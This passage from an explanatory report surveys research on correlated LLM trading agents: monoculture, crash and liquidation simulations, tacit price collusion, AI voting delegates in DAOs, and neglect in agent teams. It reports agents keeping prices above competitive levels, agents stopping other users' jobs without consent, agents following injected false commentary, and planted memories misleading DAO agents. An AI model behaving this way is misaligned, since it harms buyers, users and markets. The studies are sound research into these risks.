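The simulated investors in TwinMarket could influence one another through a forum. Agents that share a model, a prompt or a data feed can also push a price up or down together without exchanging messages. Researchers use the term "model monoculture" for many agents running on the same or similar models.

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, show how strongly a shared prompt can influence many agents at once. Their company, DXRG, was preparing a live market in which thousands of agents would use one prompt template. In an early version, a sentence about the 2.3 percent trading fee was in the eighth paragraph, and 3 percent of the agents' written reasoning mentioned it. When the developers moved the sentence to the first paragraph, the share rose to 74 percent.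 The prompt also described a token's crashing price before explaining that holders would receive compensation. Agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding the token could have paid better.

Using several models would not remove every shared habit. Barton and colleagues also describe a test that swapped token names while keeping realistic market data. Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen had similar biases towards certain names. Tokens named after animals did better than others, even when the models justified their choices by citing the data.

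### Why adding agents does not remove shared risk

Suppose *N* agents each take a position in a token, positive if they buy and negative if they sell. The variance σ² measures how widely each position swings. The correlation ρ between any two agents' positions is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average position is then

σ²/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)ρσ².

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second approaches ρσ², so adding agents cannot remove it. For 100 agents, the total is 0.01σ² when ρ is 0 and 0.505σ² when ρ is 0.5. With 10,000 agents, the total when ρ is 0.5 would still be about 0.5σ².

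The same formula gives the number of independent agents that would produce the same variance:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

If 100 trading agents have a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the effective number of independent agents is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about two. The market may therefore behave as if it had only two traders.

### How two sales can force a third

Correlation can be especially damaging in DeFi lending, where a small extra fall in price may force someone to sell. Suppose an automated market maker like the one in the earlier examples holds *x* = 1,000 ETH (ether) and *y* = 3,000,000 USDC. The price of ETH is *y*/*x*, and *xy* stays constant.

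| | ETH in the pool | USDC in the pool | Price of ETH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,000 |
| One agent sells 50 ETH | 1,050 | 2,857,143 | 2,721 |
| Another agent sells 50 ETH | 1,100 | 2,727,273 | 2,479 |
| Forced sale of 10 ETH | 1,110 | 2,702,703 | 2,435 |

The forced sale comes from a borrower who has no connection with either agent. This person borrowed 20,000 USDC from a lending contract and put up 10 ETH as collateral. The contract allows liquidation, in which someone else repays the debt and takes the collateral, once the debt exceeds 80 percent of the collateral's value. That happens when the price *P* satisfies

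20,000 > 0.8 × 10 × *P*,

which means a price below 2,500 USDC. The loan survives the first agent's sale but not the second's. The liquidator sells the 10 ETH, and the price drops to 2,435. A loan with a threshold of 2,450 would be next, which could start a liquidation cascade, a chain of forced sales that each trigger more. If ten borrowers had loans like the first one, their 100 ETH would take the price down to about 2,083.

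Now suppose each agent sells on one day in ten. If they decide independently, both sell on 1 percent of days. With a correlation of 0.5 between their decisions, both sell on

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055,

or 5.5 percent of days. Neither agent sells more often than before, so testing them separately would reveal no change.

The example leaves out trading fees and arbitrage, in which traders buy cheap ETH in this pool and sell it elsewhere until the prices match. It also assumes that the lending contract takes its price from this pool alone. Many lending contracts use external feeds that combine prices from several exchanges, so two sales in one pool often would not trigger a liquidation. Arbitrage and external feeds protect the borrower much less if similar agents sell on every exchange at once.

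### How often models make the same mistake

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulated a prediction market, where traders buy shares in the answer they think is right and the price reflects the group's view. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on questions with one right and one wrong answer. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70, so the ten provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single agent 70.2 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Markets with 20 or 40 agents did no better.

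Mixing models from four families reduced the correlation between agents' errors to 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. A cheaper measure was to give copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Varying how randomly the agents chose their words reduced the correlation about as much but lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

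Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In the 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3, preference optimisation raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68 to 78 percent, so a developer would have good reason to keep this stage.

The figure of 1.4 forecasters probably overstates the problem for trading. The study's questions concern common misconceptions, which models may have learned from the same texts. Some questions are also harder for everyone, which makes errors correlate even among independent thinkers. The study has no human group for comparison.

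*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of different models. By the formula above, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent opinions, though the paper gives 1.3. People on the forecasting site Metaculus were still much more accurate, with an error score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, so they can correct the models' shared mistakes unless they start taking their forecasts from the same models.

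### A market with a correct signal and a false one

Agents that act alike can also improve a market if they are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, September 2026) tested when similarity helps and when it hurts.

The researchers first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the gap could explain and compared the remainder, which correlated more strongly between more capable models. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than others of similar capability. The researchers estimate that even a very large group of such models would still have a variance of 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021.

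This evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because all 21 pairs come from the same seven models. The remaining trades also include sensible reactions to trends and analysts' opinions, so a high correlation does not mean that the models were wrong together.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and later fell to 90. Some traders ran on a language model and saw a noisy estimate of the true value, while noise traders bought and sold at random. All the language-model traders in a run used the same model.

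Pricing improved steadily as models replaced noise traders. When every trader except the market maker was a model, the average gap between price and true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders when it detected a gap. The agents' similarity helped here because they all pushed the price toward the true value.

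Next, the researchers gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the estimate of true value was 25 to 30 percent too high. Adding model traders now made pricing worse. With only model traders, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders. When the true value jumped, the price was too low, but many agents believed the comments and sold.

Every order moved the price towards the true value when the commentary was harmless and mixed. With the false commentary, that share fell to 68 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet. Prices also became more volatile as the share of model traders grew, even with harmless commentary.

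The experiment is strong evidence that a shared false signal can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, at least in a simple market, but weaker evidence for the title's claim about better models. Every agent in a run had the same model and the same commentary, so the results cannot separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of sharing commentary. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the damage may have come from agents following instructions, as in a prompt injection, rather than from misjudging the asset.

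### Fake headlines, stop-losses and past crashes

People usually compare joint failures of automated traders to the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices fell by about 9 percent and recovered within the hour. Nearly a trillion dollars of market value briefly disappeared. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined whether published designs for trading agents could cause or worsen such a crash.

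An audit covered 15 academic designs for trading agents, seven of which had released code. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or a position-size limit outside the language model, so a misled model could bypass both. The released programs could not place real orders, so this gap is harmless unless someone connects one to a brokerage account.

Wang and Saxena then showed three current models a fake report that US regulators were investigating a company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 percent of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold their whole position. Wang and Saxena also simulated a market of agents that sold as often as these models had. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the fake report made the price fall by at least 5 percent in 2 percent of runs. This rose to 92 percent of runs with 200 agents and all runs with 300. The sales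 all arrived within one four-minute decision cycle, faster than other traders could buy.

The models differed more when the researchers tested them with hoaxes that had once moved real markets. DeepSeek and Gemini usually sold after a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, while Luna nearly always held and often wrote that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28 percent of cases after a famous false tweet that named President Obama, but in 96 percent when the tweet said only "the President". It was apparently more cautious in the first case because it recognised the old hoax, which would not help it with a new one.

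Agents could also worsen a crash that started elsewhere. A shock the size of the 2010 crash lowered the simulated price by 9.2 percent without agents and by 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents. When those agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9 percent. Luna agents did not deepen the fall, because they did not trade on price changes alone. These numbers apply to a thinly traded stock, in which sales of 12 million dollars over ten minutes lower the price by 2.6 percent. The same few hundred agents would barely move the share price of a large company, though many memecoin pools are even less liquid than this stock.

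Stop-losses produced the closest parallel to a liquidation cascade. When each agent automatically sold after a 3 percent loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each sale pushed other agents past their own thresholds, much as in the earlier example of a thousand principals with one prudent rule. A limit that made agents stop trading after a loss, instead of selling, kept them from deepening the 2010-sized crash. An automatic trading halt had the same effect.

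Synchronised selling occurred in markets long before language models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites October 1987, when investors managed 60 to 90 billion dollars of shares with formulas that triggered sales as prices fell. In August 2007, quantitative funds with similar holdings also sold together.

Kohli replayed past crashes with simulated AI wealth advisers managing 10 percent of the market. The advisers deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40 percent, by 8.6 percentage points. But they raised the low point of the 2008 crash by 1.5 points, because they sold early and bought again before the bottom. Agents that act alike therefore seem most dangerous in fast crashes.

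### The Federal Reserve's herding experiments

Economists usually reserve "herding" for traders who set aside what they know and copy others. By that definition, language models have herded less than people. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, describes a repeat with language models of a 2009 experiment that tested 32 finance professionals. Each participant received a private signal about an asset's value, saw how others had traded, and decided whether to trade.

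Hansen and Lee gave the same task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The models made rational decisions based on their private signal 61 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 percent for people. Earlier trades led the models to ignore their signal in 0 to 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for people. In those cases, the models traded against the crowd.

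The models relied too much on their own signals and missed some profits by ignoring the useful information that other people's trades can contain. When the researchers explained how to maximise profit, the models took more account of earlier trades but remained reluctant to follow the crowd. They also made very few rational decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad, a kind of mistake that many agents could easily make together.

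These results make bubbles based on imitation seem less likely, but they do not contradict the findings on shared signals, because Hansen and Lee gave the agents separate signals and explicitly left model monoculture aside. If a thousand agents read the same news feed, each can follow its own information and they can still all sell at once.

Other work suggests that agents will sometimes follow the crowd in the narrower sense too. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) proves that, in a mathematical model where agents decide one after another, they stop using their private information once public opinion is strong enough. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which models largely copied an analyst's rating, even when it was fake. They conclude that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

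### What agents have done on live blockchains

The most direct evidence comes from DX Terminal Pro, the market for which DXRG had been testing its prompts. For 21 days, 3,505 agents traded 12 memecoins on the Base blockchain with real ETH, with a total volume of about $20 million. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model. Users could set preferences, such as risk level, and write a strategy, but could not choose individual trades.

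On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents (45 percent) bought a token called FEET within one hour. They could not message one another. Barton and colleagues explain that the agents all read the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that later agents saw. In the largest wave of selling, agents sold another token 438 times, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales.

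DXRG counted 3,878 such waves, but its threshold was only ten agents selling the same token within ten minutes. There were about 300,000 actions in the market over the 21 days, or roughly eight per token every ten minutes, so many of the waves may have been ordinary busy periods.

The main evidence of variety is also hard to interpret. DXRG reports that 92.9 percent of trades occurred in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the token, but this figure would include a period with one purchase and a hundred sales. Barton and colleagues attribute the opposing trades to differences in users' settings, strategies and existing holdings. This is plausible, and it would mean that users can create some variety even if their agents share a model.

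The cause of the waves of buying and selling is less clear. The agents shared a model, a prompt template and market data, and DXRG did not vary these separately during the event. The event also had no human group for comparison, and people crowd into popular memecoins too. Still, DX Terminal Pro shows that agents trading with real money can crowd into the same trade without communicating.

*Herding or Racing?* (2026) found that orders from different accounts on the exchange Uniswap were nearly as correlated as orders from a single account. Many of the traders looked like a herd because they were racing to respond to the price on a large centralised exchange, not because they were imitating one another. The paper recommends that researchers first account for the signals traders see, then measure herding. For FEET, this would mean asking how many agents would have bought after the same price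 rise if they had been trading alone.

Economists have a standard test for herding, the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, which estimates how much more one-sided trading in an asset is than it would be by chance. In their survey, Ren and colleagues found no study that applied either this measure or a measure of correlation between agents' positions to live agent trading. Researchers could start with DX Terminal Pro, whose trades are public.

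Regulators are already worried about larger markets. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, is concerned that agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Jonathan Hall of the bank's Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning in November (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

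Adoption of trading agents is uneven. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026 (cited in Wang and Saxena). But professional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*).

### Ways to make agents less alike

In an October 2026 study, Kohli found that using more models did almost nothing to prevent market-wide selling. The study simulates AI advisers that manage 5 percent of the stock market and form views on 20 stocks. Many of them automatically sell when prices become volatile or a client's losses pass a threshold. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading lowered the market in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods, then tested several changes.

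| Change | Effect on the worst falls | Clients' yearly return, adjusted for risk | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten model providers | No change | +0.03 points | Clients must use less popular providers |
| Make each agent's views more personal | +6% | +0.41 points | Slightly more market-wide risk |
| Add a large amount of random noise to each view | +12% | −2.26 points | About eleven times as much trading |
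| Spread each trade over five days | −24% | +0.40 points | Clients wait longer to change their holdings |
| Vary the settings of the automatic risk rules | −52% | −0.02 points | Similar clients get different protection |
| Cap the agents' trading when it becomes heavy | −35% | No change | The cap applies on 14.6% of days |
| Combine the last three | −63% | +0.36 points | The cap applies on 0.7% of days |

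Using more providers made little difference because the agents' opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another. Market-wide falls came from the automatic rules, which made agents with different opinions sell at the same time. Adding noise to the opinions didn't change those rules and led to a lot of expensive, pointless trading.

Using several providers limited the damage when one of them failed. Kohli gave all agents on one provider a false, pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by 1.05 percent when that provider served 80 percent of agents and by 0.19 percent when it served 10 percent. When agents on every provider received the false view, the number of providers no longer mattered. This fits the experiment by Ross and colleagues, in which every agent read the same false comments.

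Kohli also recommends using a variety of models to reduce crowding in individual stocks, which is closer to what happened with FEET. The study's own figures give this little support, because ten equal providers reduced such crowding by at most 5 percent. Making views more personal reduced it by 10 to 15 percent.

The best remedy depended on the rule that made agents sell. When agents sold because of volatility, varying their settings reduced the worst falls by 65 percent. When they sold after losses, varying the thresholds had no clear effect, but spreading the sales over five days reduced the worst falls by 34 percent.

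The combined measures lowered the worst falls by at least 59 percent under all 14 alternative assumptions that Kohli tried. Their cost to clients is much less certain, because the estimated effect on yearly returns in those tests ranged from a loss of 1.03 points to a gain of 2.73, and no estimate was clearly different from zero. Kohli describes this as "no measurable cost", but there could still be a real one. The agents also follow fixed rules instead of running on language models. Kohli based the similarity of their views partly on Ross and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent.

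These remedies would need to be adjusted for DeFi. A borrower cannot get a lending contract to spread a liquidation over five days, but can borrow less against the same collateral. A trading agent can divide a sale of 50 ETH into several parts, which gives arbitrage traders time to restore the price between sales. But others may recognise the first part on a public ledger and sell before the rest arrives. Kohli's simulation has no traders who do this, so it may overstate how well slower selling would work on a blockchain.

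## Collusion, voting and shared neglect among agents

Agents that sell the same token in the same minute may be reacting to the same news. Agents that charge the same high price may also be reacting in the same way, or each may be keeping its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. Economists call this second possibility tacit collusion. In an explicit agreement, the sellers settle on a price through messages or a contract. Buyers overpay in all three pricing cases, even if no principal asked for high prices.

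Correlated choices can hurt a group of agents even without collusion. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with the same information each chose a resource, and the group could complete at most eight jobs. Groups running on the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number to read raised this to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Simply varying what the agents read reduced the crowding, but it would probably not have broken up a deal between them.

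### A repeated game with two sellers

Suppose two agents sell risk reports like the five-cent one in the earlier example, and each report costs one cent to produce. A seller's daily sales are 13, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, with both prices in cents. The numbers are made up, but the structure follows the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

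| Prices | Seller A's daily profit | Seller B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 5 cents | 32 | 32 |
| Both charge 7 cents | 36 | 36 |
| A charges 5, B charges 7 | 40 | 24 |

When both sellers charge 5 cents, neither can earn more by changing its own price, so 5 cents is the competitive price. When both charge 7 cents, together they earn as much as a single owner of both businesses could. But either seller can then earn an extra 4 cents that day by undercutting the other.

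If the sellers compete every day, undercutting has a later cost. Say each charges 7 cents until one of them undercuts, after which both charge 5 cents forever. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a cent that the seller will earn tomorrow. It is close to 1 for a patient seller and 0 for one that cares only about today. Keeping the price up pays if

36 / (1 − δ) ≥ 40 + 32δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

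δ ≥ (40 − 36) / (40 − 32) = 0.5.

Both sellers have to be at least this patient. The example allows only two prices. If a seller could choose any price, the most profitable undercut would be 5.5 cents and the threshold would rise to about 0.53.

The threat also depends on the rival noticing. If it detects an undercut with probability ρ, the condition becomes

δ ≥ 4 / (4 + 4ρ).

The threshold is again 0.5 if detection is certain, but it rises to 0.8 if the chance of detection is one in four. Secret discounts therefore make collusion much harder to sustain.

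### What public prices and smart contracts add

On a public ledger, a seller has trouble hiding a discount because anyone who knows the seller's address can see what buyers paid. This pushes ρ towards 1. Software can also check prices every minute, and few sellers care much whether they earn a cent now or a minute from now, so δ is close to 1. In theory, these conditions favour collusion without communication. But new competitors can also see the high prices and may enter the market to undercut them.

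Smart contracts could let sellers collude without being patient. Suppose both sellers put a deposit into a contract that takes 5 cents from either seller for each day that seller charges less than 7 cents. A seller that undercuts then gains 4 cents but loses 5, so undercutting doesn't pay even if δ is 0. This would be an explicit agreement, and a regulator could read the contract's code.

The contract would still need data on the real price. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle, a service that brings outside data to a contract, can prove which website a figure came from but not that the figure is correct. A seller could advertise a price of 7 cents and secretly refund 2 from another address, making the real price 5 cents. All of this is theoretical, and the pricing experiments below used simulated markets without a blockchain.

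### Experiments with pricing agents

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier, but could not message the other. The competitive price was 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92.

The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One prompt instructed the agents not to undermine profitability, which brought their combined profit close to the monopoly level. The other, which included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales, led to an average price of 1.69. Neither prompt mentioned cooperation. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether either prompt would lead the agents to collude with other sellers, it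 answered no.

The agents' plans to avoid a price war seem to have helped keep prices high. Fish and colleagues reset the market to earlier moments and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but when they erased the same notes and inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by almost as much. This shows that the agents' written plans affected their prices, but not that the rival would have retaliated.

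Another result fits the repeated-game explanation less well. Telling the agents that earlier profit was better than later profit should have made them less patient and lowered prices, but the average price stayed at about 1.69. Keppo and colleagues got a clear response by giving agents a specific discount factor, either 0.95 or 0. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ran each combination of sellers ten times.

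| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two agents that care only about today | About 0% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about today | 10% |
| Two agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a patient agent on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
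| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when firms differ in the ways real firms do. Their result for unequal data is less reassuring on a public ledger, because every seller can see what its rivals charged. Differences in model size did little to reduce collusion, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price.

High prices have also appeared with newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2 and the prompt about profitability. The average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and the median was 1.72.

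*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the prompt about profitability, prices ended above the competitive price in 76 percent of runs, but with the other prompt, the average price was below the competitive price.

Garra then tested three remedies, measuring prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With the prompt about profitability, the index was 0.57 without regulation, 0.24 when the prompt warned that the market was under surveillance, and 0.08 when a simulated regulator deducted expected damages from profits. Adding a third seller that chose random prices near the competitive level lowered the index to −0.37, but a new competitor takes customers and lowers prices even where nobody is colluding. The ranking is tentative because there were only seven runs for each prompt and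 remedy, though it makes sense that changing the agents' incentives worked better than warning them.

### Forcing a seller to undercut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since profits above the competitive level can arise without it, as *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) points out. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) is less careful, inferring "intentional tacit collusion" from three experiments in which five GPT-4 firms chose how much to produce and kept prices high. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents selling several products divided the market between them, but this result also does not show what would happen if one agent abandoned that division.

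Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for cartel enforcement more directly. They copied a running market, forced one agent to cut its price by 10 percent for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the copy and the original. They counted the rival as enforcing a cartel if it responded more strongly than a seller maximising its current profit would and made the price cut unprofitable.

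Two training experiments with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, show that forcing a seller to cut its price can reveal differences that prices alone do not. One version trained against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. When Tran and Yu paired each version with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But in the first pair, a seller ignored its rival's forced cut, so the cut was profitable. In the second, the seller matched the cut in full, so the cut lost money.

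Even the second result was fragile. The sellers enforced high prices in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable.

Of nine pricing agents that received only a prompt, only GPT-5.2 punished undercutting. It matched a price cut almost exactly, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have lowered its own price by about 37 percent as much. This is some evidence that its high prices in the other experiment reflected collusion. However, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of Tran and Yu's eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

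Multiplying the currency unit by ten changed how far prices were from the competitive level in six of seven tests with open models. A real cartel's pricing should not depend on the currency unit, so these models were probably anchoring on particular numbers. Their written reasoning was also a poor guide to their behavior, since they mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of responses but never retaliated.

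According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), programs that learn to trade by trial and error can reach collusive profits either by threatening to punish one another or by sharing a learning bias that makes them all trade too cautiously. The shared bias is a form of correlation, even though the profits look like a cartel's. Tran and Yu found no punishment by prompted models in a simulated asset market, where GPT-5.5 traded at about the competitive level.

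Agents that can exchange messages can agree explicitly to collude. The same survey reports that simulated sellers colluded more when they could talk directly. But agents may not enforce their agreements. When Tran and Yu let traders running on Qwen3-8B exchange messages, about 80 percent of the messages proposed acting together, but no trader punished cheating or threatened to.

| | What happens when someone forces one agent to undercut | What else to look for |
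|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The rival responds no more than its current profit would justify | The pattern changes with the model, prompt, currency unit or data feed |
| Tacit collusion | The rival responds strongly enough to make the cut unprofitable | Prices fall when sellers can no longer see what rivals charge |
| Explicit agreement | The rival or a contract may penalise the cut, but talk without enforcement is also possible | Messages, shared instructions or contract code that set the price |

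An agent's own account should carry little weight in such an investigation. Ren and colleagues rank it below records the agent does not control and tests that rerun its decisions. Investigators usually cannot copy a live market, so they would need to rerun the agents in an approximate replica or compare similar markets after a real price cut. Even proof of tacit collusion may not settle the legal question, because competition law mainly concerns agreements between people.

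### When agents vote in a DAO

DAOs commonly give members one vote per token, so a member with 1,000 tokens has 1,000 votes. Members who don't have time to study every proposal can delegate their voting power to someone else while keeping the tokens. If the delegate is an AI agent, it can vote on behalf of many holders at once. An agent that only advises holders can have nearly as much influence if they routinely follow its advice.

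Low turnout increases this influence. In a DAO with 10 million tokens, holders might use only 2 million in a typical vote. If agents running on one model vote on behalf of holders with 1.2 million tokens, they represent 12 percent of all tokens but cast 60 percent of the votes. If the model misreads a spending proposal and the agents all vote for it, they form a majority, and a smart contract may make the payment automatically.

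Dividing votes among several agents helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five delegates have equal voting power and each misjudges 10 percent of proposals. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong on about 0.9 percent of proposals. If they share a model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 10 percent.

Voting agents also have to read the proposal, so its author can use it to send all of them a prompt injection. The CrAIBench tests showed that planted memories can mislead individual agents in simulated DAO tasks, but they did not show that an attacker could win a vote this way.

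Delegates running on the same model may vote alike without any contact, so identical votes would not prove collusion. Delegates may also trade favours tacitly, with each supporting the other's proposals because it expects support in return. An explicit agreement could be a smart contract that pays token holders for voting a certain way. If votes are public, the contract could check each one before paying, much as a cartel can use public prices to check that its members are keeping to their agreement.

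To tell these cases apart, an investigator could rerun the agents on the same proposal with everyone else's votes hidden. If they still vote alike and a different model votes differently, correlation is the likely explanation. A delegate that withdraws its support from another delegate after that delegate votes against its proposal looks more like a partner in a tacit exchange. Hiding votes until the deadline would make such exchanges harder within a single vote, but would not prevent a shared misreading.

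### When each agent leaves the problem to another

Agents can also cause harm by neglecting a problem that any one of them would have dealt with if it had been working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders often fail to help in an emergency.

In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients needed treatment for sepsis. Either a single agent wrote it alone, or a manager divided the work among eight coders running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than 1,000 dollars per patient on average. It could not do both, because catching that many cases in the test group would cost at least 1,445 dollars per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

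The share of sepsis cases caught by programs from Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, was 59 percentage points lower when the model worked in teams than when it worked alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict from a model's general ability how a team will behave.

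In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. The coders mostly stayed within their assigned parts. Accounting for these behaviours reduced the estimated gap by 84 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the behaviours after being told how each run turned out, which may have biased the labels, though it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. For the recommender, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

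The remedies provide further evidence. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to focus on safety. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. In the sepsis task, putting one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average across the models. A written safety specification raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The share caught by a single agent was 24 points higher than the ordinary team's.

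The combination was also the most reliable remedy for the recommender, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. In a third set of tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, Claude's developer. Still, the difference between making everyone responsible and making one agent responsible supports their explanation well, at least in the sepsis task. A DAO that uses separate agents to read proposals, check prices and sign payments could benefit from a similar lead.

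### One agent for each user

The teams in those experiments worked for one principal, but agents on open platforms usually have different principals, whose goals may compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. It used 77 scenarios in four settings, each with a resource that could not satisfy everyone. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.

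| Shared resource | One agent for all | One agent per user, with messaging | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI jobs | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead with instructions to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code to a project | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | A stated order of priority |
| A clinic's calendar | 84.3% success | 70.5% success | Firmer instructions on booking urgent patients |
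| Group orders and travel bookings | Honoured a particular user's request more often | Honoured it less often | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

At the clinic, success meant booking an urgent patient in time and finding a new appointment for the patient who lost their place. In the group bookings, the single agent honoured the chosen request about twice as often as the teams did, on average across the models.

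Teams with a shared budget showed something close to diffusion of responsibility. As they grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent with Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents also interfered too much. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good group result can hide unfair treatment of individual users.

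Adding communication did not always help. Opus 5 teams at the clinic had a success rate of 81.0 percent without direct messages and 69.5 percent with them in matched runs. Teams without direct messages could still share information through patient notes. In the group bookings, users' requests nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but the agent often checked out before reading them. The requests were in its context at checkout in only 47 to 67 percent of cases.

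Putting one agent in charge of checkout had little effect. In reruns of failed Opus 5 bookings, teams with a lead succeeded in 47 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent for unchanged teams. Making agents read their messages first raised the success rate to 73 percent. At the clinic, firmer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95.3 percent, above that of the single agent. The single agent had not received those instructions, so this result does not show that teams do better when both have good guidance.

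These failures can occur without a shared bias or an agreement between agents. Researchers can test for neglect by giving the whole task to a single agent running the same model, as both studies did. If that agent handles a problem the team ignored, dividing the work probably caused the neglect.

Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents that meet in a shared workspace may have no lead agent. Appointing one could help users who share a budget or calendar, but it would be a bad idea with the two sellers of risk reports, because a single agent in charge of both would charge 7 cents.

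## Halting, tracing and reversing agent actions on a blockchain

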